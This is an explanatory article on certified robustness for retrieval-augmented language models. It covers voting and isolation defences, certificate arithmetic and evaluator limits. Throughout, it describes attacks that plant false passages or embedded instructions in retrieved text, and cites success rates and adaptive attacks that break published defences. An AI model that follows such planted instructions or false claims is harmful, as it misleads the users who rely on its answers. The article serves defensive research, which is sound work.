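# Certified robustness for free-text answers from language models

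## Language models, corrupted inputs and certificates for classifiers

Certified robustness is the branch of machine-learning security that uses proofs. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can spoil a stated property of a system's output, such as the correctness of an answer. Researchers first developed certificates for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a few fixed categories, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. Language models write their answers as free text instead, and attackers have found ways to insert misleading material into the text those models work from. Researchers have more recently asked whether a proof can also cover free-text answers, and many of the methods for this come from the work on classifiers.

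### From a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, parts of rarer words, and punctuation marks. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) uses an estimate of roughly 50,000 tokens for the vocabulary size. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a special end token.

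Suppose the question is "What is the highest mountain?" In an example with made-up numbers, the model might give "Mount" a probability of 0.7 and "Everest" 0.2, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. If "Mount" is chosen, the model might next give "Everest" 0.95 and "Fuji" 0.01. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later choices, so one different token early on can completely change the rest of the answer.

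Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. The common alternative draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs can differ. Under greedy decoding, the same input always gives the same text, so the whole system is a fixed function from inputs to answers, which is much easier to prove things about. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) mostly use greedy decoding for this reason in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. They describe their defence as the first with certificates for free-text answers.

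A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and models also make things up. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard but partial remedy, in which the system first looks up relevant text and then has the model answer from it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a database of texts, a retriever and a language model. One of the paper's databases, for a set of questions called Natural Questions, held 2,681,468 texts. The retriever turns the question and each text in the database into vectors (long lists of numbers) and picks the k texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The system then joins these k texts to the question, adds an instruction to answer from them, and gives the model the result as one long input. On the open web, a search engine takes the retriever's place.

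For the mountain question, with k = 10, the retrieved texts might include an encyclopaedia entry on Everest, a trekking company's page, an article on how surveyors measure height, and a page about Mount Fuji that uses the word "highest" often.

### Planted passages

Anyone who can get text into the database may be able to get it in front of the model. An attacker can edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website, and an employee can add a document to a company's private database. Zou and colleagues point out that a planted passage must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to fetch it, and must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer. Getting the passage fetched is difficult when the retriever picks only ten texts from millions, but the attacker can choose the question and write the passage to match it.

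The passage can do the second job in two broad ways. It can contain a false statement, for example that Mount Fuji is the highest mountain, along with some invented circumstances to support it. Or it can contain an embedded instruction for the model to drop its task and output something else. The model receives the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages in one stream of tokens and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart.

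Xiang and colleagues tested both attacks on undefended systems, with one planted passage among ten. On 100 Natural Questions items, Llama 2 (a small open model from 2023) gave the attacker's answer 93% of the time when the planted passage contained an instruction and 38% of the time when it contained a false statement. The other nine passages did not help much, because the model processes all ten as a single text and nothing limits the influence of any one of them.

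That model is old, but some of these findings carry over to newer systems. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable website to genuine search results and tested 17 models. The worst result came from GPT-4.1-mini in a simple search set-up, which gave an unsafe answer in 90.5% of trials. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were generally more resistant. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,520 trials on systems that search repeatedly and then write a report. Embedded instructions had almost no effect, but planted pages that contained only an invented criterion for comparing the candidates made the attacker's candidate the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports.

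That last result comes from one sandbox, and it would be rash to lean on it too hard. But it suggests that models are getting better at ignoring stray commands faster than they are getting better at doubting what they read. This matters for defence, because a filter that hunts for instructions has nothing to find in a passage that merely makes a false claim. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, built an attack entirely out of such claims, with one document per question, and reached the attacker's answer for 61% to 91% of questions. (They used small open models and cut-down databases, which presumably made the retriever's part of the attack easier.)

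### Why passing a test is weak evidence

When researchers test a defence by attacking it and counting the failures, the count depends on who is attacking. A defence that stops every attack in a published collection may still fail against a new one written by someone who knows how the defence works.

For years, researchers published defences for image classifiers at leading conferences, and other researchers kept breaking them with variants of simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) found the same pattern in language models. The paper tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, against attacks adapted to each one using automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. One of them, Spotlighting, marks the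 trusted text with special delimiters to distinguish it from the rest. The attack success rate against Spotlighting was as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed set of attacks, but above 95% when the attack was tuned to the defence.

A defence's accuracy against tested attacks is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. The true figure may be far lower, which only a stronger attack would reveal. A certificate proves that the answer to a given question stays correct under every attack within a set budget, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The share of test questions with such a proof, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

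The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most b of the k passages that reach the model, a limit called the attacker's budget. Within that budget, the proof covers any content in the attacker's passages, even if the attacker knows the model, the question and the defence in full detail. It does not cover an attacker who controls b + 1 passages. Whether a particular b is realistic is a judgement about search engines and databases that cannot be settled mathematically.

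A proof can cover every possible passage, even though there are infinitely many, because it doesn't depend on their content. Designers assume that each corrupted passage has whatever effect the attacker would most like, and they build the system so that even the most damaging effect of one passage is small. The rest of the proof is arithmetic.

### The voting certificate

We can make the mountain question multiple choice, with Everest, K2 and Fuji as the options. We then run the model ten times, each time with the question and one of the ten passages, rather than giving it all ten at once. In each run the model votes for one option, and the option with the most votes is the final answer. A corrupted passage appears in only one run, so it can change only one vote.

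Say that Everest gets 7 votes and Fuji gets 3. The attacker replaces b of the ten passages. The most damaging choice is to replace passages that had voted for Everest and make them vote for Fuji, so that each replacement costs the winner a vote and also hands one to the runner-up. (Boosting K2 instead would be a waste, because it starts further behind.) Write v₁ for the winner's votes and v₂ for the runner-up's. After the attack, the winner has at least v₁ − b and the runner-up has at most v₂ + b. The answer is safe if

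v₁ − b > v₂ + b, which is the same as v₁ − v₂ > 2b.

The left-hand side of the second inequality is the margin, and here it is 4.

| Passages replaced (b) | Everest, at worst | Fuji, at best | Is the margin of 4 above 2b? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | No (a tie) |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | No |

A 7 to 3 split therefore survives one replaced passage but not two. If the three dissenting votes had been split, two for Fuji and one for K2, the margin would have been 5 and the answer would have survived two replacements. A unanimous 10 to 0 vote survives four. No vote survives five replacements out of ten, and it is hard to see how one could, since a human reader with no other knowledge would also be unable to choose an answer if half of the sources were false.

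The rule above cautiously counts a 5 to 5 tie as a loss. If the system instead breaks ties by a fixed order and Everest comes first, a 7 to 3 split means Everest still wins after two replacements. Details like this change certified scores slightly without making the system safer.

The rule also depends on what the attacker can do. Xiang and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who can add passages but cannot change the existing ones. If b new passages enter the top ten, they displace the b lowest-ranked original ones, which are known in advance. One can therefore count only the votes of the k − b passages certain to remain and require a margin above b rather than 2b, because the displaced votes have already been subtracted. In the earlier 7 to 3 split with b = 2, if the two lowest-ranked passages both voted for Everest, the remaining vote is 5 to 3, and the margin of 2 gives no guarantee.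 If one voted for Everest and the other for Fuji, the remaining vote is 6 to 2, and the margin of 4 makes the answer safe. The same ten votes would not be safe against an attacker who can replace any two passages.

The certificate proves that the answer stays the same, which is useful only if the answer was right to begin with. Seven votes for the wrong answer, Fuji, would earn it the same protection. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the questions whose protected answer is correct. A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, because the calculation assumes that the attacker fully controls every corrupted vote, and a real corrupted passage might not change the model's answer.

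Xiang and colleagues tested the rule for added passages on 100 multiple-choice questions about current events, with ten Google Search passages per question and a budget of one. With Mistral-7B, another small open model, voting answered 81% of the questions correctly when there was no attack, and the margin was big enough to prove the answer correct for 71%. The ten-point gap is fairly modest for a guarantee that holds against every possible planted passage.

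### Where the rule comes from

Before the voting rule was used on retrieved passages, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved it in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for image classifiers whose training data an attacker had tampered with. They divide the training examples into separate groups, train one model on each group, and let the models vote on every new image. Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and therefore one model and at most one vote. The rest of the argument is the same as for passages. Their theorem shows that the winner survives a number of such changes equal to half its margin, rounded down, after accounting for the tie-break. Ghitu and Wicker restate the rule as a margin of at least 2b + 1 (in the notation used here), which is equivalent to a margin above 2b because votes are whole numbers.

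Taking a vote among models trained on different samples of the data was a familiar technique well before 2020. In the classical versions, though, the samples overlap, so that one bad example can end up in the training data of many voters. Levine and Feizi made the groups disjoint. They also took care over how an example gets its group: a fixed formula computes the group from the example's own content and from nothing else. If the formula depended on, say, an example's position in the list, then one insertion at the top could shift every later example into a different group and disturb all the voters at once. (They describe the method as a non-random relative of randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority result.)

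Replacing a passage can change only one vote, because the new passage stays in the same run, but altering a training example can change two. The formula assigns examples to groups by their content, so an altered example may move to a different group. One group then loses an example and another gains one, which can change both groups' votes. Levine and Feizi therefore count an alteration as one removal plus one insertion. If ten such models vote 7 to 3 and ties count as losses, the result is guaranteed against one added or one removed example, but not against one altered example. The certificate depends on how many votes a single change can affect, which must be worked out separately for each kind of attack.

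### Free text has no list of options

All of this relies on counting votes for the same answer. Suppose the model has no list of three options and answers "What is the highest mountain?" in its own words. Seven uncorrupted passages might now yield "Mount Everest", "Everest", "Everest is the highest", "Sagarmatha" (the Nepali name) and three more variations. These answers agree, but a program that compares strings counts them as seven different answers with one vote each, so two planted passages that both yield "Mount Fuji" win. The margin rule still applies, but the correct answer has no margin for it to protect.

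The natural fix is to group answers by meaning before counting them. The obvious way to do this is with another call to a language model, but its input would then include the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues warn that a corrupted answer can still interfere with the step that combines the answers, even when each passage has had its own separate run. For example, the answer could contain an instruction to count every answer as Fuji. If the grouping model followed it, one planted passage would control far more than one vote, and the proof would no longer hold.

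The possible answers also can't be listed in advance. Using Ghitu and Wicker's round figures of 50,000 tokens to choose from and an answer 100 tokens long, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible outputs, a number with about 470 digits. Few of them are sensible, but many are correct answers to the mountain question in slightly different words. This also weakens the voting certificate, which guarantees that the output does not change. For a classifier, a changed output is a changed answer. In free text, an attack that turns "Mount Everest" into "Everest is the highest" changes nearly all of the output but does no harm, whereas changing one word to give "Mount Fuji" makes the answer wrong.

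## What a guarantee about a free-text answer can say

Voting on whole answers works less well as the answers get longer. Suppose that, given the same text so far, two uncorrupted passages lead the model to the same next token 95% of the time, which is probably too high. Two three-token answers then match exactly about 86% of the time, but two 100-token answers match only about 0.6% of the time. If the model wrote ten biographies of the same person from ten different passages, each would get one vote.

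Researchers have to decide what the proof should protect before they can repair the counting. Requiring the same text is one of several options, and the choice determines what an attacker can still do to a certified answer.

### What a proof can hold fixed

The strictest guarantee is that the attack changes no token of the answer. Ghitu and Wicker call this stability. They give the example of a laboratory instruction to add 2.3g of CuSO4 to a solution and heat it to 60°C. An attacker could change 2.3g to 2.2g, or CuSO4 to CuSO3, by altering one character, and this might ruin the experiment, so a guarantee that tolerated small changes would be of little use. Stability is stricter than necessary for the mountain question, where most rewording is harmless.

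A guarantee can also rule out particular text and let everything else vary. Ghitu and Wicker call this validity, and their example is cleaning advice that must never tell the reader to mix bleach with ammonia. It doesn't matter whether the advice opens with "You should" or "To sanitize". However, somebody has to write down the forbidden phrases, and a list containing only "mix bleach with ammonia" would miss "combine ammonia and bleach".

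Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, settle for making forbidden text improbable, whatever the user's prompt. They use two models. The main model proposes an answer y to the prompt. A guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, assigns y a probability G(y) without receiving the prompt at all. The system returns y only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(cN) times G(y), where N is the number of tokens in y and c is a setting that the operator chooses. Otherwise it tries again, and after T failed attempts it declines to answer. On any one attempt, the chance of proposing and returning y is therefore at most 2^(cN) · G(y), and over all attempts

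probability of returning y ≤ T · 2^(cN) · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt can raise the probability above the bound. If a forbidden answer has ten tokens and the guide model gives each one a probability of 0.01, the bound with c = 2 and T = 1 is about 10⁻¹⁴.

That bound applies to one exact text. Forbidden content can take too many forms to list, so Emde and colleagues compute the bound for each text in a finite sample. They suggest that a service handling ten requests a second would need a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to limit forbidden answers from the sample to one a year. This is correct for a single text, but if the sample holds a thousand texts, each just under the bound, the total could be about a thousand a year.

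A guarantee can also concern meaning. The designer represents text as a vector, called an embedding, and tries to prove that the attack can move it only a limited distance. *PRA-RAG* (2026), for instance, samples several subsets of the retrieved passages and combines their embeddings in a way meant to resist a few corrupted ones. Equivalent answers such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should lie close together, but "Mount Fuji is the highest" may lie close to them as well, since it is about the same subject in nearly the same words. *CLEV* (2025) tested embedding similarity as a way to mark answers and found false positives of 17.7% to 29.7% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. Many of the wrongly accepted answers were related to the right one.

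### Bounds on the average error

The guarantees so far concern a single answer. Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *C-RAG*, bound the average error over a whole population of questions. The operator collects N calibration questions with reference answers, drawn from the same population as the questions that users will ask, and runs the system on them. Each answer gets an error between 0 and 1. In the experiments this is one minus ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference. The average error on the sample, R̂, then gives an upper bound α on the average error in the population. One version of α is the value above R̂ that solves

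R̂ ln(R̂/α) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − α)) = ln(1/δ)/N,

where δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample makes the bound fail. (The method also computes a second bound from the binomial distribution and uses the smaller of the two.) With a measured error of 0.10 on 1,000 questions and δ = 0.1, the value in the paper's experiments, α comes to about 0.12. That is a fairly tight result for very little work, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

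Kang and colleagues prove a bound on the mean error, although they state the result as though it held for the error on one test question. They acknowledge in their appendix that "generations with excessive risks can exist". A mean error of 0.10 might mean that every answer is slightly off, or that one answer in ten is completely wrong.

An attacker who picks the question can exploit a bound on average error. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions equally often and the system always fails on 100 of them. The average error is 0.10 and the bound holds, but anyone who asks one of those 100 questions succeeds every time. Kang and colleagues extend the bound to a changed mix of questions if the new mix is within a stated Hellinger distance of the old one. This distance runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with nothing in common, and in their experiments the bound remained informative up to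 0.2. An attacker who asks only the 100 bad questions produces a mix at a distance of about 0.83. Planting a passage is worse because it changes the system's answers as well as the mix of questions, and the calibration run measured the old answers.

An average suits the purpose of *C-RAG*, which Kang and colleagues designed for ordinary unreliability. An operator can use it to estimate how many bad answers to expect in a normal month. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) takes the same statistical approach to certifying the quality of the retrieval step. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines a different average, the expected probability that a model's decision stays the same after a small change to its input, but here too an attacker has no reason to choose a typical change.

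### The certified score

Xiang and colleagues define a guarantee that covers each question separately and still tolerates harmless rewording. Let q be the question, a the reference answer and P the k passages that the retriever returns when there is no attack. Write A(P, b) for the set of all passage lists that an attacker could produce from P by inserting b passages, with any content and in any position, and so pushing out the b lowest-ranked originals. Let D(q, P′) be the text that the defended system writes from a list P′, and let M(r, a) be the evaluator's score for an answer r, which is never negative. The system is τ-robust on the question if

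M(D(q, P′), a) ≥ τ for every P′ in A(P, b).

The certified score is the largest τ for which this holds. Every system is τ-robust with τ = 0, so only a positive score is informative.

Xiang and colleagues design D so that, for many questions, every list in A(P, b) leads to an answer in a finite set R. They compute R, score each answer in it, and take the lowest score as τ, so they don't have to check every list. If R consists of "Mount Everest", "Everest" and "Everest, in the Himalayas", the certified score can be 1 even though the attacker has some control over the wording. If R holds three biographies that score 72, 64 and 51 out of 100, the certified score is 51. Only the scoring step uses the evaluator, so changing the evaluator leaves the rest of the proof the same.

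Classification is the special case in which M gives 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. In the vote with added passages, if the winning label has a margin above b among the k − b passages certain to remain, R contains only that label, and τ is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the margin is too small, the procedure returns 0. Certified accuracy is the average of these zeros and ones over the test questions.

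Other choices of M reproduce some of the earlier guarantees. If M gives 1 only when the answer is identical to the one the system writes without an attack, a certified score of 1 is the stability guarantee. If M gives 0 to any answer that contains a forbidden phrase and 1 to the rest, a certified score of 1 is the validity guarantee.

All of this requires D(q, P′) to be one fixed text. If the system draws its tokens at random, almost any text has some small chance of appearing, and the worst possible draw will usually score 0 even without an attacker. Greedy decoding with a fixed tie-breaking rule removes this problem. The proof also assumes that the model gives the same partial answer from an untouched passage during an attack as during certification. A system that must sample needs a bound on probabilities instead, like the one from Emde and colleagues.

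### What the evaluator counts as correct

A certified score is only as meaningful as the metric M. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues use a string match, which gives 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response and 0 otherwise. If the reference is "Everest", this can give 1 to a wrong answer that mentions Everest and 0 to a correct answer that uses another name for the mountain.

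| Response | String match | Actually correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 1 | Yes |
| Sagarmatha | 0 | Yes |
| Not Everest, as many people believe, but Mount Fuji | 1 | No |
| Everest and Mount Fuji, which are equally high | 1 | No |

The third response mentions the right answer but denies it. The fourth contains the correct answer but adds a false claim, a class of response that *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) calls overinclusive-invalid. The same paper points out that a request such as "name three cities in Europe" has many correct answers with no word in common, so a single reference string can't cover them all.

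On ordinary answers, string matching errs mostly by rejecting correct ones. Its strictest form, exact match, requires the whole response to equal the reference. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) found that exact match rejected 78% of the answers that people judged correct and accepted only 1 of the 239 that they judged wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), about half of exact match's failures were answers that meant the same as the reference but were worded differently. Exact match can also accept a wrong answer, because the same string can mean different things. In an example from *CLEV*, a model gave "1944" as the year a war started, which matched a reference that meant the year it ended.

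Exact match would reject the last two responses in the table, but it would reject "Mount Everest" too. Partial match, which requires only part of the response to match, is more lenient, but it still gives lower scores than a judging model, a language model instructed to grade answers. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the same system scored 78.1% by partial match and 90.0% by a judging model.

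A certificate is misleading if the evaluator accepts a wrong answer, whereas rejecting a right one does no harm beyond making the certified score too low. With the string match above, a certified score of 1 proves that the response will contain the word "Everest" whatever the attacker does, and the denial also contains that word. Such denials are presumably rare in ordinary output, but an attacker would look for them. Whether the attacker can force one depends on how the defence combines its partial answers.

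A judging model should cope better with denials. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that a judging model's verdicts agreed closely with human ones on 240 examples built around negated questions. But judges also make errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists known problems that include sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and to the position of the answers. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With that judge, a system that is right half the time would score 60%, and a system that is always wrong would score 30%.

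Researchers can correct such an average using a sample of answers with human verdicts. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction depends heavily on the judge's quality, and that using one sample to correct the scores of two models can make the worse one look better. Correcting an average also doesn't reveal which individual verdicts were wrong, so it can't repair the certificate for a particular question.

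Taking the lowest score in R also changes how the judge's errors add up. Suppose that R holds 20 correct answers and that the judge has a 10% chance of rejecting each, independently of the others. All 20 pass only 12% of the time, so the question will usually go uncertified. Assuming independence makes this figure too low, because nearly identical answers tend to get the same verdict. Now suppose that R holds a single wrong answer, which the judge has a 30% chance of accepting. The chance of a false certificate is then also 30%. Judge errors therefore mostly lower the certified score when R is large, and are more likely to produce false certificates when R is small.

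*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) states formally that a certificate based on an automatic detector carries over to the true standard only if the detector agrees with an ideal judge. An attacker can also target the automatic judge, as Maloyan did with success rates of up to 73.8%. This matters if the attacker's words can end up in the final answer.

### Benchmarks and deployed systems

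Computing τ requires the clean list P and the reference answer, which a researcher has but a deployed system lacks. The proof requires P because it starts from the untouched passages and covers what an attacker could do to them. Xiang and colleagues therefore separate the inference algorithm, which answers questions, from a slower certification algorithm, which evaluates it on test questions. When a real user asks a new question, the retrieved passages may already include planted ones, and nobody has supplied the correct answer. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes its defender as not knowing which documents are poisoned or what the answer should be.

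A deployed system can still prove something weaker: that its output is the same as it would have been without the attack. Suppose ten passages arrive, the vote is 7 to 3 for Everest over Fuji, and at most one passage is planted. The clean list is unknown, but it differs from the received list in at most one passage. The clean vote was therefore at least 6 to 4 for Everest, so Everest would have won anyway. If two passages may be planted, the clean vote could have been 5 to 5, and the proof fails. In general, if up to b passages may be planted, the margin must exceed 2b, the same condition as for an attacker who replaces passages. The voting certificate also applies from the received list to the clean one because "differs in at most b passages" is a symmetric relation. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates for training data likewise do not assume that the data are clean.

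The deployed version of the guarantee is harder to obtain. Suppose ten clean test passages vote 6 to 4 for Everest, and the lowest-ranked one votes for Fuji. With b = 1, a researcher discards that passage, counts 6 to 3, and certifies the answer, because an added passage can bring Fuji only to 4. A deployed system that retrieves the same ten passages can't certify the answer, because the margin of 2 is not above 2b. One of the Everest passages might have been planted and displaced a passage about Fuji, in which case the clean vote was a tie. An attacker would be unlikely to plant the correct answer, but the system can't use that to rule out this case because it can't tell which answer is correct.

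Like any voting certificate, the deployed proof protects right and wrong answers equally. The operator could use a benchmark to measure how often protected answers are right, but that figure would be an average over questions, and the attacker can choose a question where protected answers are right less often.

A guarantee of unchanged output can still be useful. Ghitu and Wicker sketch a payment assistant that marks each part of a proposed transfer with the number of training examples an attacker would have had to change to alter it. The assistant shows weakly protected details in red so that the user, who knows what the transfer is for, can check whether they are correct.

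### When false sources match the true ones

Defences of this kind can't work for some questions. Xiang and colleagues divide the retrieved passages into useful, harmless but unhelpful, and malicious ones, and argue that the task makes sense only when the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones.

The reason is that the same passages can appear in two cases with different correct answers. Suppose three genuine passages support Everest, three planted ones support Fuji, and four are irrelevant. Now suppose instead that Fuji really is the highest mountain, the three Fuji passages are genuine, and an attacker planted the three about Everest. The system receives the same ten texts in both cases. Because it is deterministic, it gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. No method of combining the passages can avoid this, because the passages don't contain the information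 needed to tell the two cases apart. If the malicious passages outnumber the useful ones, the attacker can make the false answer look better supported than the true one.

This condition is stricter than requiring most of the retrieved passages to be clean. Quan and colleagues start from the common assumption that fewer than half of the passages are corrupted. But if four passages are planted, three are useful and three are irrelevant, the clean passages are in the majority and the false evidence still outweighs the true. Quan and colleagues also assume, among other things, that the clean passages resemble one another in a model's internal representation.

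The number of useful passages also varies by question, so the same budget can be tolerable for one question and too large for another. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with ten passages, certified accuracy fell as the budget grew and reached zero at a budget of five.

The argument assumes that the system has no other information to use. Search rank and dates might help, but Xiang and colleagues exclude them because an attacker can manipulate both. They also exclude the model's own memory. A model that can answer questions about Everest from memory could ignore all ten passages, so planted text would not affect it. Its certified accuracy would then equal its ordinary accuracy, which makes it a useful baseline for any defence. This baseline is very low for recent events. Without any passages, Llama 2 correctly answered 2% of Xiang and colleagues' short-answer questions about current events.

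## Limiting how many partial answers an attacker controls

When all k passages share a single prompt, one planted passage can change how the model uses all the others, and researchers cannot find the finite set of answers needed for a certified score. Xiang and colleagues designed their defence, RobustRAG, to keep the passages separate.

### Isolation

RobustRAG splits the retriever's ranked list of k passages into m = ⌈k/w⌉ groups of w consecutive passages. It runs the model once per group, with the question and that group's passages, and tells it to reply "I don't know" if the passages contain nothing relevant. An aggregation rule then combines the m partial answers.

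Each passage belongs to exactly one group, so b corrupted passages can affect at most b groups, and fewer if some of them share a group. At least m − b groups therefore contain none of the attacker's text, and with greedy decoding, their partial answers can't depend on what the attacker wrote. For example, if ten passages are split into groups of two and one passage is corrupted, the attacker can change at most one of the five partial answers.

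The "I don't know" replies keep irrelevant passages out of the count. Suppose each passage has its own group, four passages support Everest, five are off-topic and one is a planted page about Fuji. The model abstains in the five off-topic runs, and Everest wins 4 to 1. If the model had to answer every time, it would guess in those five runs, and its guesses could add votes to any answer.

Isolation limits how many partial answers the attacker controls but not their content, so the aggregation rule still has to cap the weight of each one. A vote does this for multiple-choice questions. For free text, RobustRAG either counts keywords or adds up next-token probabilities.

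### Adding passages and replacing them

When each group contains one passage, the rule from the multiple-choice vote applies. The winner must lead by more than b votes among the original passages that remain after the attack. Injected passages displace only the b lowest-ranked original passages.

Let v₁ and v₂ be the votes for the winner and the runner-up among all k clean passages, and suppose that e₁ of the displaced passages voted for the winner and e₂ for the runner-up. The answer is safe if

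(v₁ − e₁) − (v₂ − e₂) > b, which is the same as v₁ − v₂ > b + e₁ − e₂.

The winner must pass the same check against every other option. If the displaced passages were all off-topic, e₁ and e₂ are both zero and the winner's lead must exceed b. An attacker who can replace any b passages will pick ones that voted for the winner, so e₁ = b, e₂ = 0, and the lead must exceed 2b.

Search engines tend to put less useful passages lower down, so injection usually destroys little evidence. Replacement can destroy the best of it. Xiang and colleagues measured the difference with the model Mistral-7B, ten passages and a budget of one:

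| Questions | Aggregation | Certified accuracy, injection | Certified accuracy, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current events, multiple choice | Voting | 71% | 59% |
| Current events, short answer | Keywords | 38% | 28% |
| Current events, short answer | Token probabilities | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | Token probabilities | 29% | 13% |

The defended system is the same in both columns, and only the assumed attacker changes. Xiang and colleagues concentrate on injection because most published attacks use it, and their headline scores are for injection. But someone who edits a Wikipedia page that already ranks highly is replacing a passage, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for a system that relies on pages anyone can edit.

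### Larger groups and shifting positions

When each group holds two or more passages, inserting one passage can change every group. Suppose six passages are grouped as (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). If the attacker inserts a passage X at the top, passage 6 drops out and the groups become (X, 1), (2, 3) and (4, 5). Only the first contains the attacker's text, but the other two are also new. The model never answered from passages 2 and 3 together in the clean run, so that run can't show what its answer would be.

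This can change the result. Suppose that passage 2 is off-topic, passage 3 is a page about Fuji that uses the word "highest" a lot, and passage 4 is a clear encyclopaedia entry on Everest. The group (3, 4) may well answer Everest, and the clean vote may be unanimous. After the insertion, the only relevant passage in the group (2, 3) is the Fuji page, so that group may answer Fuji. The group with the planted passage also votes for Fuji, and the attacker wins by 2 to 1. The planted passage has then changed two votes, including one from a group that contains no planted text.

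Levine and Feizi avoided this in their work on training data by computing each example's group from its own content. Xiang and colleagues keep the position-based groups and do more work in the certification. They go through every position where the b planted passages could land, regroup the list each time, discard the groups that contain planted text, and certify with what remains. The certified score is the lowest score over all of these cases. In the six-passage example there are six positions but only three distinct cases:

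| Position of X | Groups after the attack | Groups the proof can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | (X, 1) (2, 3) (4, 5) | (2, 3) (4, 5) |
| 3 or 4 | (1, 2) (X, 3) (4, 5) | (1, 2) (4, 5) |
| 5 or 6 | (1, 2) (3, 4) (X, 5) | (1, 2) (3, 4) |

The calculation does not use the planted text, so the list of cases is finite whatever X contains. In a vote, both usable groups have to give the same answer in all three rows. They then outvote the planted answer 2 to 1, whereas if they disagree, the planted vote can break the tie.

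For replacement, the certification tries removing each possible set of b passages and inserting b planted ones in every possible position. This turns the three cases above into twelve. With ten passages and a budget of two, there are 45 × 45 = 2,025 combinations before removing duplicates. The deployed system does none of this computation, because it only answers from the one list it receives.

### Choosing the group size

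Each planted passage takes its honest neighbours down with it. In groups of two, two planted passages out of ten are 20% of the text but can spoil 40% of the partial answers. Even a unanimous vote is safe only if m − b > b, so larger groups quickly use up the budget that a system can tolerate. With ten passages:

| Group size (w) | Groups (m) | Largest budget a unanimous vote survives |
|---|---|---|
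| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. Larger groups should improve the model's answers by giving it more to work from. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, accuracy without an attack generally rose with w, while certified accuracy fell.

Small groups do worst on questions that need facts from several passages. "Who was president of the United States when climbers first reached the top of Everest?" needs one passage that gives the year, 1953, and another that says who was president then. With one passage per group, no run has both facts, so every run should abstain unless the model supplies the missing fact from its training. With groups of two, if the two passages land at random places among the ten, they share a group one time in nine. One such group isn't enough for a certificate, because with a budget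 of one the correct answer needs at least two votes. The retriever would have to find each fact twice, and two groups would each have to contain both facts. Groups of five would bring the two passages together more often (four times in nine), but ten passages make only two such groups, which is too few to certify any answer.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) make this a general objection to isolation in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. They say that isolation assumes each retrieved document is enough to answer the question alone and the retriever reliably finds many such documents, and that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Not every document has to be enough, since off-topic groups can abstain. But enough groups must be able to answer on their own to outvote the attacker, and I think the objection is basically right for questions like the one about the president.

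Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer. For others, they suggest splitting the question into parts and defending each part separately. The system would first find the year of the climb, then the president in that year. This seems promising, but the proofs for the parts would have to be combined. The second search depends on the answer to the first, so if an attacker can choose between two acceptable wordings of that answer, the second step needs a certificate for both. The attacker would also get a new budget of b passages for each search.

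### What keeps the budget small

All of these proofs take as given the attacker's budget b, the number of corrupted passages that reach the model. This may be very different from the number in the database. An attacker who plants a thousand passages has a budget of one if the retriever picks only one of them, and a budget of ten if all ten passages it picks are the attacker's.

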